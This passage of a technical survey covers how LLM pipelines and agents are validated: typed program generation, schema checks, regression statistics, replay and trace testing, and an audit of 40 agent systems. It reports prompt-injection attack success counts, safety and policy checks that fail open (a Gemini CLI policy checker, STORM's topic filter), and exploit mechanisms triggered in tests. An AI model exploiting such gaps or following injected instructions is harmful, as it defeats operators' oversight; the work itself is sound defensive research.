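
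Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand. The sample excluded CrewAI, the framework behind more than half of the configurations, because its developers define tools in Python. In 27 cases the item was missing, and in the other 23 the Python code or an environment setting supplied it, so the tool's precision (the share of its reports that are right) was 54%. When the tool could also read the Python code, precision rose to 96% on this sample and to 100% on a larger one of 175. The 100% figure is less certain because, for CrewAI, it relied on general knowledge of the framework rather than an inspection of each file.

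An auditor who has only the configuration file may therefore not be able to tell what instructions a step had or when it was supposed to stop. Keeping the whole definition in one place, or storing the code with the trace, would solve this.

### Checking programs before they run

Types are more useful when the model writes a program, because a compiler can then check how its parts fit together. In *LACUNA*, a system by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), the developer leaves a gap in a Scala program and states the type of the value that belongs there. When the program reaches the gap, it sends the model the task, the expected type and the surrounding code. The model writes code to fill the gap, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it there. If the code passes, it runs. Otherwise, the model receives the compiler's errors and tries again.

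The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole, so rejected code has no effects. In one example, the model had to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code subtracted correctly but then returned a sentence, so the compiler rejected it and the balance stayed at 100. A language without this check would have changed the balance before reaching the faulty line. The code can also use only the tools available at the gap it fills, which limits what it can do if the model reads text containing malicious instructions. In a test with 949 such attacks, 7 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 with o4-mini.

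On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was the best of three models. It answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, and the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code it wrote. On 392 customer-service tasks, the same model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The abstract describes these results as "on par", but a gap of 14 points is large. Type checking may not be the main cause of the gap, since LACUNA also requires the model to write Scala, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of its code in the retail tasks.

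Zhao and colleagues state the main limitation: "Well-typed is not correct." If the calculation step required a number, the compiler would reject the text "12.5%" but accept code that divides the increase by the later revenue instead of the earlier one, which gives 11.1%.

PlanCompiler, by Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, gives the model less freedom. The model chooses operations from a fixed list, such as reading a file, filtering rows or writing to a database, and connects them in a plan. A program then makes seven checks:

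1. Every operation in the plan is on the list.
2. Every connection joins two operations in the plan.
3. The output type of each operation matches the input type of the next.
4. The plan contains no loops.
5. No operation is left unconnected.
6. Every operation after the first has exactly one input.
7. Every required setting is present.

If the plan passes every check, the program assembles it from code that people wrote in advance and runs it without calling the model again. Otherwise, the program runs none of the plan.

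The seventh check began to cover sorting after a problem during development. The sort direction was originally optional, so when a plan omitted it, the program used the default order even if the task required the opposite. Making the direction compulsory let the check detect plans that omitted it, but a plan that states the wrong direction still passes.

Harikumar tested 300 data-processing tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded. PlanCompiler solved 278, even though it used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, for the plans. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote ordinary Python code, solved 202 and 187 respectively. The comparison somewhat favours PlanCompiler because Harikumar designed the tasks around its list of operations. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from giving a column a name such as "total" where the test required "count", the name PlanCompiler's counting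 operation always uses.

The checks rejected nine of the 22 failed plans before anything ran, all because of mismatched types around a database. The other 13 passed all seven checks and ran without an error, but produced the wrong output. In these, the model had skipped the counting operation and counted in a database query instead. The query was a free-text setting, and the program checked only that it was present. A single free-text field can thus let the model bypass the restrictions in the rest of the plan.

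### How often valid output is wrong

Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, measured form and content separately on five business tasks. They ran 300 invented cases, such as invoices and support requests, three times each through six Python implementations, for 5,400 runs with GPT-4o-mini. One program checked each output against a schema, and another scored its content from 0 to 1. The table counts the outputs that satisfied the schema but scored below 0.99.

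| Task | Valid outputs | Valid but below 0.99 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Extracting fields from documents | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Deciding how to handle a request | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |
| All tasks | 3,691 | 1,290 | 35% |

These figures differ from ordinary error rates because one wrong field is enough to bring an extraction's score below 0.99. The best implementations still got about 92% of the fields right. No person has confirmed the low scores, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so current ones would probably do better. But a single wrong field still matters in a pipeline. A revenue record in which only the year is wrong would score fairly high, because its number, currency and scale are right.

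The study's comparison of implementations is less reliable. Three of the six produced valid output in fewer than 40% of runs, but one of these, which used no framework, reached 100% in a smaller test with 25 cases. A technical fault in the main test may therefore explain part of the difference.

Replies can have a valid form more often even as fewer of them succeed. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) prepared four versions of the evidence for each of 60 consumer complaints: the original, one shortened by a lossy summary, one with parts missing, and one with contradictions. The model GLM-5.2 processed every version in three steps, which made a decision, audited it and dealt with any problems. With the original evidence, 42–52% of the replies at each step had a valid form, and 42–52% were successful. With the damaged evidence, 53–88% had a valid form,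 but none were successful at any step.

The rise in valid replies may be specific to this experiment, which used one model in a single run and started from a low level. The fall to zero is in replies that Rahman counted as successful, meaning that the form was valid and the model itself had given a positive judgment in one of the fields. No person judged the replies. All 85 valid replies based on the original evidence had a positive judgment, and none of the 385 based on damaged evidence did, so the problem was visible in the model's own output. A gate that checked only the form would have let all 385 through, even though this one field was enough to reject them.

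The extraction schema could use the same method. The model would fill in a field for whether the filing gives the revenue for each year, and a gate would stop the run if the answer is no. This would catch a missing page or an unreadable table, but not the swapped years, because a model that has misread the columns would still mark both figures as present.

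## How can a pipeline be regression-tested when its answers vary from run to run?

Developers need to know whether a pipeline still works after each change. In ordinary code, a regression test that newly fails suggests that the change caused the failure. A model's replies vary from run to run, so a single pass or failure is only weak evidence of whether the change broke the pipeline.

### What can change

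*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for regression-testing agents, lists four parts that can change: the prompts, the tools, the model with its settings, and the program that connects the steps. The data can change too. For example, a company might add a column of restated figures to its revenue table, and the extraction step may never have handled one.

Developers make most of these changes themselves and can run tests first. But tests that run only when the code changes will miss a provider's update to the model, so some tests have to run on a schedule.

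### Why answers vary at temperature zero

In practice, a model's replies vary even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to how servers process different users' requests together.

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In the lab's example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends partly on the batch's size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The same batch would give the same result every time, but a user can't control the other requests in it.

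The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. A different token can then score highest, and the rest of the reply follows from it. *Temperature zero is not determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B and received 80 different replies, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. The model has more chances to diverge in a long report than in a short extraction record.

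*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) finds that, even when requests are sent one at a time, replies can differ when the server reuses stored work from an earlier request with the same beginning. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* was therefore only roughly right that an unchanged prompt gives the same reply at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) names regression suites among the tools that rely on this assumption. Fixing the random seed does not help either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice among tokens, not the arithmetic that produces their scores.

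Whoever runs the server can remove the variation by adding numbers in the same order for every batch size, though this slows the server somewhat. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes checking replies and redoing the parts that differ, which according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds overhead roughly in proportion to the requests that need it. Developers who use a provider's model usually can't choose either method. Even if they could, repeatable replies would only let them reproduce a failure. They would still have to estimate how often the pipeline is right on untested filings.

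### How a change to one step breaks another

A change can also cause a failure in a step that nobody edited. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper describes systems at Google in which trained models use each other's outputs. If a model has adapted to an error in its input, correcting the error makes the model's output worse. When several models correct for one another, improving any one of them can make the whole system worse.

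When one step of a language model pipeline has been adapted to another step's errors, the adaptation is usually in a prompt. Suppose the extraction step always drops the heading "in thousands", so the developer has added a line to the writing step's prompt saying that all figures are in thousands. The writing step receives 540,000 and correctly reports revenue of $540 million. Then the provider releases a better model, which applies the heading and returns 540,000,000. The extraction step now does better on its unit tests, but the report gives the revenue as $540 billion. A test of the growth rate would still pass, because growth is unchanged at 12.5%.

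Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen version of an input until someone has fully vetted the new one. For a pipeline, this means staying on a dated version of the model for as long as the provider offers it. A scale field in the extraction contract would have prevented this failure, because the writing step would have read the scale from the record instead of assuming it. But developers can't expect to find every such assumption, so after changing one step they should retest both that step and the whole pipeline.

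### Comparing pass rates

Because single runs are unreliable, the developer has to run the old and new versions many times and compare how often each passes. Any of the assertions or judge models described earlier can determine whether a run passes. Bhardwaj gives an invented example in which a model update reduces the share of correct answers from 93% to 71%. A single run of the new version would still pass 71% of the time, and a single run of the old version would fail 7% of the time.

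The number of runs depends on how small a fall the developer wants to detect. Let *p* be the old pass rate and *q* the new one. The approximate number of runs needed for each version is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

*z*₁ sets the rate of false alarms. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. *z*₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real fall of this size, and is 0.842 for 80% power. For a fall from 93% to 71%, the term in square brackets is 0.0651 + 0.2059 = 0.271, and the squared difference is 0.0484. The result is 6.18 × 0.271 / 0.0484, or about 35 runs.

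| Old pass rate | New pass rate | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 71% | 35 |
| 93% | 83% | 128 |
| 93% | 88% | 423 |
| 93% | 92% | about 8,600 |

A few dozen runs will reveal a collapse in the share of correct reports, but detecting a five-point drop takes more than 400 runs of each version, and most teams can't do enough runs to detect a one-point drop. Readers would still care about a five-point drop, because a fall from 93% to 88% raises the share of wrong reports from 7% to 12%.

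The formula assumes the runs are independent. Running one filing 35 times shows how reliably the pipeline handles that filing, but is weak evidence about others. To find out how the pipeline does on filings in general, the developer needs many different filings. Both versions should get the same ones, so that neither has an easier set. The developer should also store the old version's results, since the old model may no longer be available when a problem appears.

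AgentAssay turns the comparison into one of three verdicts. The developer first chooses *δ*, the smallest fall that matters.

- FAIL means that the fall is statistically significant and that the observed fall is at least *δ*.
- PASS means that there is no significant fall and that there were enough runs to detect a fall of *δ*.
- INCONCLUSIVE covers everything else.

Under Bhardwaj's deployment rules, FAIL blocks the new version and INCONCLUSIVE leaves the decision to a person. This third verdict is useful because five passes out of five would look like success in an ordinary test report, but five runs are far too few to rule out a serious regression.

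If the true fall is 22 points and the developer also sets *δ* to 22, the observed fall will by chance be smaller than *δ* in about half of all comparisons. The verdict will therefore be FAIL only about half the time, even with the 35 runs that should detect a regression of this size 80% of the time. Setting *δ* to 10 points solves this, but PASS then requires about 128 runs per version.

False alarms add up across scenarios, as they do across the assertions in a gate. If nothing has changed and 50 independent scenarios are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/50, the next with 5%/49 and so on. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but each scenario needs more runs to reach the same power.

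### Saving runs

Bhardwaj estimates that running a complex agent 100 times in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000, at $5–15 per run. AgentAssay reduces this cost in several ways, three of which matter most.

A regression test can stop early when the evidence is clear, using a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the pipeline should pass at least 90% of the time, and the developer wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%. The program keeps a score that starts at 0. Each pass adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, so one failure counts as much as almost six passes. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and 90% power, testing stops with PASS when the score falls to −2.25 or below, and with FAIL when it rises to 2.89 or above. The test can therefore end after 20 passes in a row from the start, or after five failures.

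AgentAssay also reduces each trace to a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions. This uses more information from each run than a pass or fail result does, but it detects any change in behaviour, good or bad. The test would flag a new model that writes shorter reports even if every figure were right, and it would probably miss one that swaps the two years, because the number of steps and the length of the answer would stay the same.

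Finally, some checks can use existing traces. A developer who adds a condition to a contract can check it against last month's traces without calling a model. But this can't show whether a new version of the pipeline is worse, because the new version has no traces until someone runs it.

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay with five models and three kinds of task, in 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The comparison of methods below uses four of these models.

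| Method | New runs per check | Checks that detected a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Pass rate with early stopping | 22 | 0% |
| Fingerprints with early stopping | 20.3 | 86% |
| All methods, including stored traces | 0 | 94% |

Bhardwaj presents the last column as detection power and concludes that fingerprints find what pass rates miss. But Bhardwaj had not introduced any regressions, and the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the pass-rate tests correctly detected none. The fingerprints did pick up differences in behaviour, but the experiment can't show whether any of them mattered to a user. The last row involved no new runs, so it can't be a test of a new version.

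Early stopping saves runs, but probably fewer in practice than in these tests, which stopped after 22 runs because every run passed. For a pipeline with a true pass rate of 90%, the sequential test described above would need slightly more than 50 runs on average. Cost may also matter less than Bhardwaj's estimate suggests. On average, 100 runs of these simple tasks cost only about 29 cents, so a team with a similarly cheap pipeline can afford the 423 runs.

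### Stand-ins and recorded runs

Many changes affect only the code around the model. Developers can test these without any variation in the model's answers, usually by replacing the model with a mock, a stand-in that always returns the same text. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends mocks because they make tests repeatable, fast and cheap. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, likewise recommends stand-ins for unit tests and live calls for integration tests.

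In the filing example, a mock could return an extraction record without a scale, and the test would check that the gate rejects it. This tests only the gate and the code around it. It doesn't measure how often a real model omits the scale, and the developer has to think of the fault before writing the mock.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) takes the replies from a real run instead. Its tool records the input and output every time the program calls a model, calls a tool or chooses the next step. It can then replay the whole run from the record without calling a model. It also offers "cut-point replay", in which the developer chooses which parts to take from the record and which to run live with new code.

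In one test case, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the model passes 1,000 to the trading tool as the number of shares, and the tool sells them for about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the tool. Cut-point replay takes the model's faulty request from the record and runs the new tool live, so the test shows whether the limit blocks the sale. If the tool's result also came from the record, the test would show the same bad sale whether or not the limit worked.

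Chawla and Koul built six such incidents. In the other five, an agent issued a refund as large as the order number, paid in the wrong currency, emailed too many people, sent money to a substituted account, and deleted a production file. For each incident, they tested the original code, a fixed version, and a version with a harmless edit. Cut-point replay gave the right result every time. Replaying everything from the record failed every version, including the fixed ones.

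They also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see which ones the tests would catch. Cut-point replay caught 51 and full replay caught none. Another 110 changes made no difference on the recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 affected only details that the tests ignored, such as a status label. Cut-point replay caught every change that let the original unsafe action through, but each recording tests only one input.

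The experiment's main limitation is that Chawla and Koul used simulated models that always gave the same reply. The experiment shows that replay can test a fix to the surrounding code, but not how well the method works when a real model runs live and its replies vary. They also wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, and each incident had only three steps.

A developer could use the same method after the pipeline reports revenue of $540,000. The test would take the recorded extraction reply, which lacks a scale, and run the new gate on it live. If the gate triggers a retry, the retry also has to run live because the record contains no second reply. If the developer rewrites the extraction prompt instead, replay doesn't help because the recorded reply came from the old prompt. The developer would then need to do many live runs and compare pass rates.

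### Testing a relation between answers

Testing live runs requires an oracle, which is a way to judge whether an output is correct, but often nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. Huo and colleagues suggest two established methods that check outputs against a general rule instead of an exact answer.

In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for all of them. For the filing pipeline, it could generate revenue tables with random figures and check that the report never describes a fall when revenue has risen.

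In metamorphic testing, the developer changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and compares the two outputs. Suppose a program swaps the two year columns in a filing, moving each heading with its figures. The filing still contains the same information, so the extraction records should be the same.

This test can catch the swapped years that passed every schema check in the previous section. A model that always treats the first column as the earlier year will report a fall of 11.1% when the latest year comes first, and growth of 12.5% when it comes second. These answers contradict each other, so the developer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the company's revenue. The test would miss a model that picks one division's revenue instead of the total, because the model would make the same mistake in both versions of the filing.

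Random variation can also cause violations of the relation. If the extraction step is right 93% of the time, and its errors are independent and always take the same form, two runs on the same filing will disagree about 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07). The developer should therefore measure how often answers disagree when the columns stay in place, and check whether they disagree more often when the columns are moved. Bhardwaj recommends comparing the violation rates of the old and new versions in the same way as their pass rates.

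### Checking the trace as well as the result

A run can break a rule and still reach an acceptable result. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer, Alice, who asks an airline's agent to add a bag to Bob's booking. The agent adds the bag and charges Bob's credit card. The database then contains an ordinary booking with one extra bag, and only the trace shows that the wrong person asked for it.

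AgenTest derives rules from an agent's prompt, its tool definitions and a model's general knowledge of the business. It writes each rule as a precondition ("Given"), a triggering request ("When") and a postcondition ("Then"). A rule for the filing pipeline could be "Given a filing with no revenue for 2024, when the user asks for the yearly change, then the report must not state a percentage." The system sets up a situation where the rule applies, has a model play the user, and checks the messages, tool calls and database changes. Most of the checks are ordinary code, and a judge model handles the rest.

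Quan and colleagues tested customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They derived 551 rules, and human reviewers judged 88% of them correct. The agents broke 89 rules when using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when using Qwen-3.8-Flash. In 60% and 59% of the faulty runs respectively, the final state of the database alone did not reveal the fault. In 42% and 37% of them, the database had not changed at all. In the others, it ended in a state that a fault-free run could also have produced.

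These percentages count faulty runs, not distinct faults, and they come from tests designed to make agents break particular rules. They may not apply to ordinary use, or to fixed pipelines that never change a database. But the same problem can occur in the filing example if a change to the program makes it skip the review step. A report may still be correct, so a test that reads only the report will pass, while a check on the trace will fail. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a trace checker that tests, among other things, whether steps ran in the required order and whether the values passed to a tool came from the earlier conversation.

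The choice of test inputs strongly affected the results. When the simulated users stated their requests and answered questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke only 6 rules. It broke the other 83 when the users behaved less predictably, for example by agreeing to a change before the agent had explained it. A regression suite made up of tidy filings could miss failures in the same way, so it should include restated figures, unusual column orders and missing years.

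The two models also failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V4-Flash misapplied 17 rules that it had tried to follow, and Qwen-3.8-Flash misapplied 45. Test results for one model therefore don't carry over to another, but the rules do, because they depend only on the prompt, the tools and the business. Quan and colleagues suggest rerunning the same rules whenever the model changes. People still need to review the violations that AgenTest reports, since only 161 of the 195 it reported for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were real.

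The checks can also break when someone edits them. To catch this, *AgentTrustCI* (2026) stores traces together with the verdict each should receive. If a trace with a known fault passes its check, the test suite reports an error. A developer could store the trace of the $540,000 report with a failing verdict. If someone later loosens the gate so that it accepts a record without a scale, the suite will report the problem without calling a model.

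## How well do existing systems check their model calls?

Weng and colleagues examined to what extent developers write assertions, schemas and regression tests, looking at 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems with 13.4 million lines of code. They traced each model reply through the program to the places that use it, whereas Liu's lint study started from configuration files.

### Finding a check that isn't there

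Reading the code shows which checks exist, but not which ones are missing. For example, no line of code will show that an extraction step never checks the scale of a figure. Weng and colleagues therefore needed to describe what each call site should check without repeating the code's omissions. They used four agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and restricted what each could see.

| Agent | What it receives | What it writes |
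|---|---|---|
| Specification | The call site and the code around it | What the call has to achieve, without copying any existing check or format |
| Derivation | Only the specification | The expected contract |
| Extraction | Only the code | The implemented contract |
| Comparison | The specification and both contracts | A verdict on each expected constraint |

For the filing pipeline, the specification might be that the first step finds a company's revenue for two years, and that later steps calculate the change and write a report. The derivation agent could work out from this alone that each figure needs a scale. It could add a constraint only if it could describe a failure that the constraint would prevent. The constraint also had to accept every legitimate reply and not follow from the other constraints.

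The comparison agent counted a constraint as satisfied if the code enforced it at the right point, strongly enough and on every path, and as a gap otherwise.

Three of the study's authors reviewed the agents' work and made 17,428 judgments. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. Like the agents, they could not see the code when they reviewed the expected contracts. The first two agreed closely (0.91 to 0.99 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because both approved most of what the agents had written. Approving a plausible constraint is easier than thinking of one, so the reviewers may have accepted some that they would not have required themselves.

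### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues also gave each constraint an assurance level, which describes how firmly the program makes it hold.

| Level | What the program does | What can break the constraint | Example from the filing pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and never checks | A model error, or text in the input that the model follows as an instruction | The prompt asks for the scale of each figure |
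| Code-checked | Tests the reply, and rejects or repairs a bad one | A bug in the check | A gate rejects records without a scale |
| Capability-bound | Never gives the model the means to break it | Nothing | The reviewing step has no way to edit the draft, so it can't change a figure |

"Nothing" is slightly idealised, since the code that withholds a capability can have bugs too.

The agents found 5,017 constraints in the 40 systems, and the programs enforced 78% of them through code or restricted capabilities. Enforcement was weakest in the request itself, where 67% of the constraints were prompt-only. Code can't check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 prompt-only constraints concerned only the form of the reply, which code can always check. In TradingAgents, where models act as financial analysts, one prompt asks for at most eight market indicators with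 exact names. The program checks that the reply contains a tool call, but it doesn't count the indicators or compare their names with the list.

Capability restrictions were rare even where the expected contract required them. Of the constraints that should have had one, only 25% did, while 40% had a code check instead and 8% had only an instruction in the prompt.

### What the replies control

One reply can contain several outputs with different uses, such as a tool to call and a message for the user. Of the 917 outputs in the study, 48% could determine which operations the program ran next or could run as code. Only the program or other models used 73% of these, so no person saw them before they took effect.

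The researchers could compare calls that influenced decisions with other calls in 23 systems. In 18 of them, developers gave the calls that influenced decisions no stronger protection than the rest.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

Only 5.3% of call sites satisfied their whole expected contract, and the median call site satisfied a third of it. Yet at 82% of call sites, the program checked something in code both before and after the call, so counting checks would overstate how well most calls were protected.

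A single unmet constraint is enough for a call site to fail, so the 5.3% figure is less informative than the share of expected constraints that were unmet across all call sites, which was 63%. If a call site has four constraints and meets each with an independent probability of 37%, it will meet all four only 1.9% of the time. Even at 90% per constraint, about a third of such call sites would fail. The 63% also includes many partial successes. For 39% of the expected constraints, the program had a check that covered only some values, conditions or paths, while for 15% it had no check.

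Postconditions had the most gaps, with 72% unmet, even though developers had written 97% of their existing postconditions in code. These checks often tested for the wrong things. Code that cleaned up a reply occurred 557 times and code that handled errors or retried occurred 479 times, but only 114 checks tested whether a value was on an allowed list or within a range. A filing pipeline built this way would repair badly formed JSON but never compare the revenue figure with the filing.

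Ten patterns account for 99% of the gaps. The examples below show what each could look like in the filing pipeline.

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked call inputs | 330 | The program calls the extraction step with an empty file |
| Unchecked content | 253 | It accepts a figure that does not occur in the filing |
| Partial format check | 249 | It checks for a number but not for a currency |
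| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The prompt does not say whether to use original or restated figures |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | The draft passes when the review call fails |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The program runs a tool that it never offered to the model |
| Path-dependent check | 101 | It checks the scale on the first attempt but not after a retry |
| Faulty request assembly | 93 | It cuts off the filing before the revenue table |
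| Over-broad authority | 90 | The reviewing step can overwrite the extraction record |
| Prompt-only check | 43 | The prompt asks for two records, but nothing counts them |

### Checks that fail open

A check fails open if a fault in the check lets the action go ahead, and fails closed if the fault stops it. Weng and colleagues found a check that clearly fails open in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The check, an optional safety feature, asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

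The policy check returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. Five of its six exits allow the call, and it can deny the call only if it can read the reply. Two later guards would stop the call if the policy check reported an error, but they never do because the check returns an ordinary approval instead.

STORM, the article-writing system with the 12 handoffs, has a related flaw. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No.", with a reason if the answer is no. The program checks only whether the reply begins with "No". It approves the topic after any other reply, including a lower-case "no" or a reply declining to answer.

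The reviewing step of the filing pipeline could have the same fault. If the program publishes every draft unless the review begins with "Reject", it will also publish when the review is empty or begins with "I would reject this". The developer can fix this by having the program publish only when the review contains "Pass" in the required form. This will block some good drafts whose reviews are badly formatted, but a retry can usually fix those.

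A check can also reach the right decision without having any effect. In Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, a policy component correctly denied a prohibited click in every test run, but the code that performs the clicks never reads the component's decision.

### How many gaps matter?

Most of the gaps in the study could not cause a security problem. Weng and colleagues traced each one by hand to check whether a bad value could reach code that would act on it.

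| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Gaps between the expected and implemented contracts | 1,697 |
| Gaps on outputs where a bad value could do harm | 290 |
| Gaps where the missing constraint would have prevented or limited that harm | 114 |
| Distinct mechanisms behind those 114 gaps | 60 |
| Mechanisms that the researchers triggered in tests | 38 |
| Triggered mechanisms where a code fix stopped the original exploit | 38 |
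| Triggered mechanisms that the fix blocked completely | 23 |

Of the 1,407 gaps that dropped out at the first stage, 716 arose before the model had replied. In another 303 cases, a different check stopped the bad value or limited it to a safe range. The count fell from 290 to 114 because many gaps were on a dangerous output but were unrelated to the danger. For example, a missing check for empty replies makes no difference when the harmful reply is not empty.

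However, a gap that is harmless for security may still make a report wrong. The researchers excluded 132 gaps because they could only make a run fail or lower the quality of its result. A gap that lets a report give revenue as $540,000 would belong in this group. The study therefore can't show how many of the 1,697 gaps lead to wrong answers, and for a pipeline like the example, probably well over 114 of them matter.

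Model errors could set off 22 of the 60 mechanisms without any attacker. JARVIS uses a language model to assign tasks to other AI models. In all five runs, the language model chose one that was not on the list of candidates, and the program accepted the choice. Checking that the choice is on the list would prevent this.

The tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of each system's usual model and made at most ten attempts to find a request that worked. They show that 38 mechanisms can cause harm, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Of the 22 mechanisms that never triggered, 15 were blocked because the model or its provider's safety layer declined to produce the harmful value. Another model might produce it, so a developer who changes models could lose this protection even if the code stays the same.

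The code fixes ranged from 1 to 366 lines. Existing unit tests could run for 19 of the patched mechanisms and all passed, so the fixes broke nothing that those tests cover. The other 15 mechanisms remained partly open, often because blocking them would require a judgment about meaning or a stronger sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Weng and colleagues also tried labelling untrusted text in the prompt for three mechanisms. The label removed the harmful effect in one and changed nothing in another, while the third showed no harmful effect even without the label. They reported all 38 mechanisms privately to the maintainers, with patches.

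### How far to trust the expected contracts

The percentages of unmet constraints all depend on contracts that the systems' developers did not write. Another team might require less, particularly since a constraint counts as unmet even when the code covers its main path. The specification agent also saw the code, so it could have copied some of the code's assumptions into the specifications. Reviewers flagged 48 specifications for this reason, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

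People may disagree about whether a call site needs a certain constraint, but the evidence from running code does not depend on that judgment. It shows, for example, that Gemini CLI's policy check approves a tool call when the request to the model fails. The study therefore gives strong evidence that widely used systems have serious gaps and that these often take little work to fix, but weaker evidence for the exact share of constraints that developers miss.

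### Do the developers' tests cover this code?

Tests could make up for missing checks if they caught the faults before release. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured test coverage of the code that depends on model output in ten popular agents. On average, the tests ran 44% of that code's lines and 41% of its branches, which are the alternative paths a condition can select.

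A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it. Xiong and colleagues therefore used mutation testing, as Chawla and Koul did, making small changes to the code to see whether the tests caught them. The tests caught 33.6% of the changes on average, from 3.6% for RD-Agent to 70.9% for Kimi Code. Kimi Code's developers have built reusable helpers that produce realistic mock replies and tool results, so a new test needs little preparation.

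The researchers also examined 700 conditions in this code by hand. In 47% of them, the program checked only whether a value was present or had the right shape, which fits Weng and colleagues' finding that programs check form more than meaning. The tests tried every outcome for 26% of the conditions and no outcome for 50%. They tried every outcome for only 9 of the 51 conditions that handle error recovery. A check that fails open does so on these error-recovery paths, so a developer could run the full test suite many times without seeing it happen.

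Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a model to write tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, including 88 previously unknown ones, and developers had confirmed 69 when the paper appeared. On a separate set of 250 past bugs, its tests caught 43, while the best general-purpose test generator caught 2.

Developers rarely test the prompts themselves. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 759 test functions from 39 frameworks and 439 applications. About 1% tested a prompt and 5% tested the part that contains the model, while 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests covered tools and similar components. DeepEval, a library that tests outputs with judge models, appeared in about 1% of the application tests. Each of these small percentages is based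 on a handful of tests. The study counted only Python functions that follow the usual naming rule for tests, so it would have missed prompt evaluations kept in separate scripts.

Such scripts seem to be fairly common. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found evaluations, benchmarks or similar material in 50% of them. It found that 87% had conventional tests and 61% had security or safety tests, but only 5% tested how the agent handles malicious instructions in its input. A project counts if it has even one test, so these figures are upper limits on how many projects test each area well. The study also found that 97% of the projects offer several routes to similar capabilities, such as a command line and a plugin that can both change files. This is another example of the path-dependent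 pattern, since a check on one route may not cover the other.

### What companies do instead

Companies that run agents for real users rely mainly on people to evaluate them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of 86 deployed or pilot systems and interviewed 20 teams. Human evaluation was the main method for 74%, and 75% used no formal benchmark, relying instead on expert feedback or on comparing versions with real users. Developers also kept most systems simple, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person intervened. These percentages are rough because the participants came partly from the researchers' own networks and the data are from 2025.

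Human review is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that 71% of all model outputs never reach a person, because people usually review the finished work and most outputs are intermediate. An analyst who reads the report from the filing pipeline sees the result of the third step, but not the extraction record behind it. The analyst may notice that $540,000 is far too low for a large company, but is much less likely to notice that growth of 12.5% should have been a fall of 11.1%.

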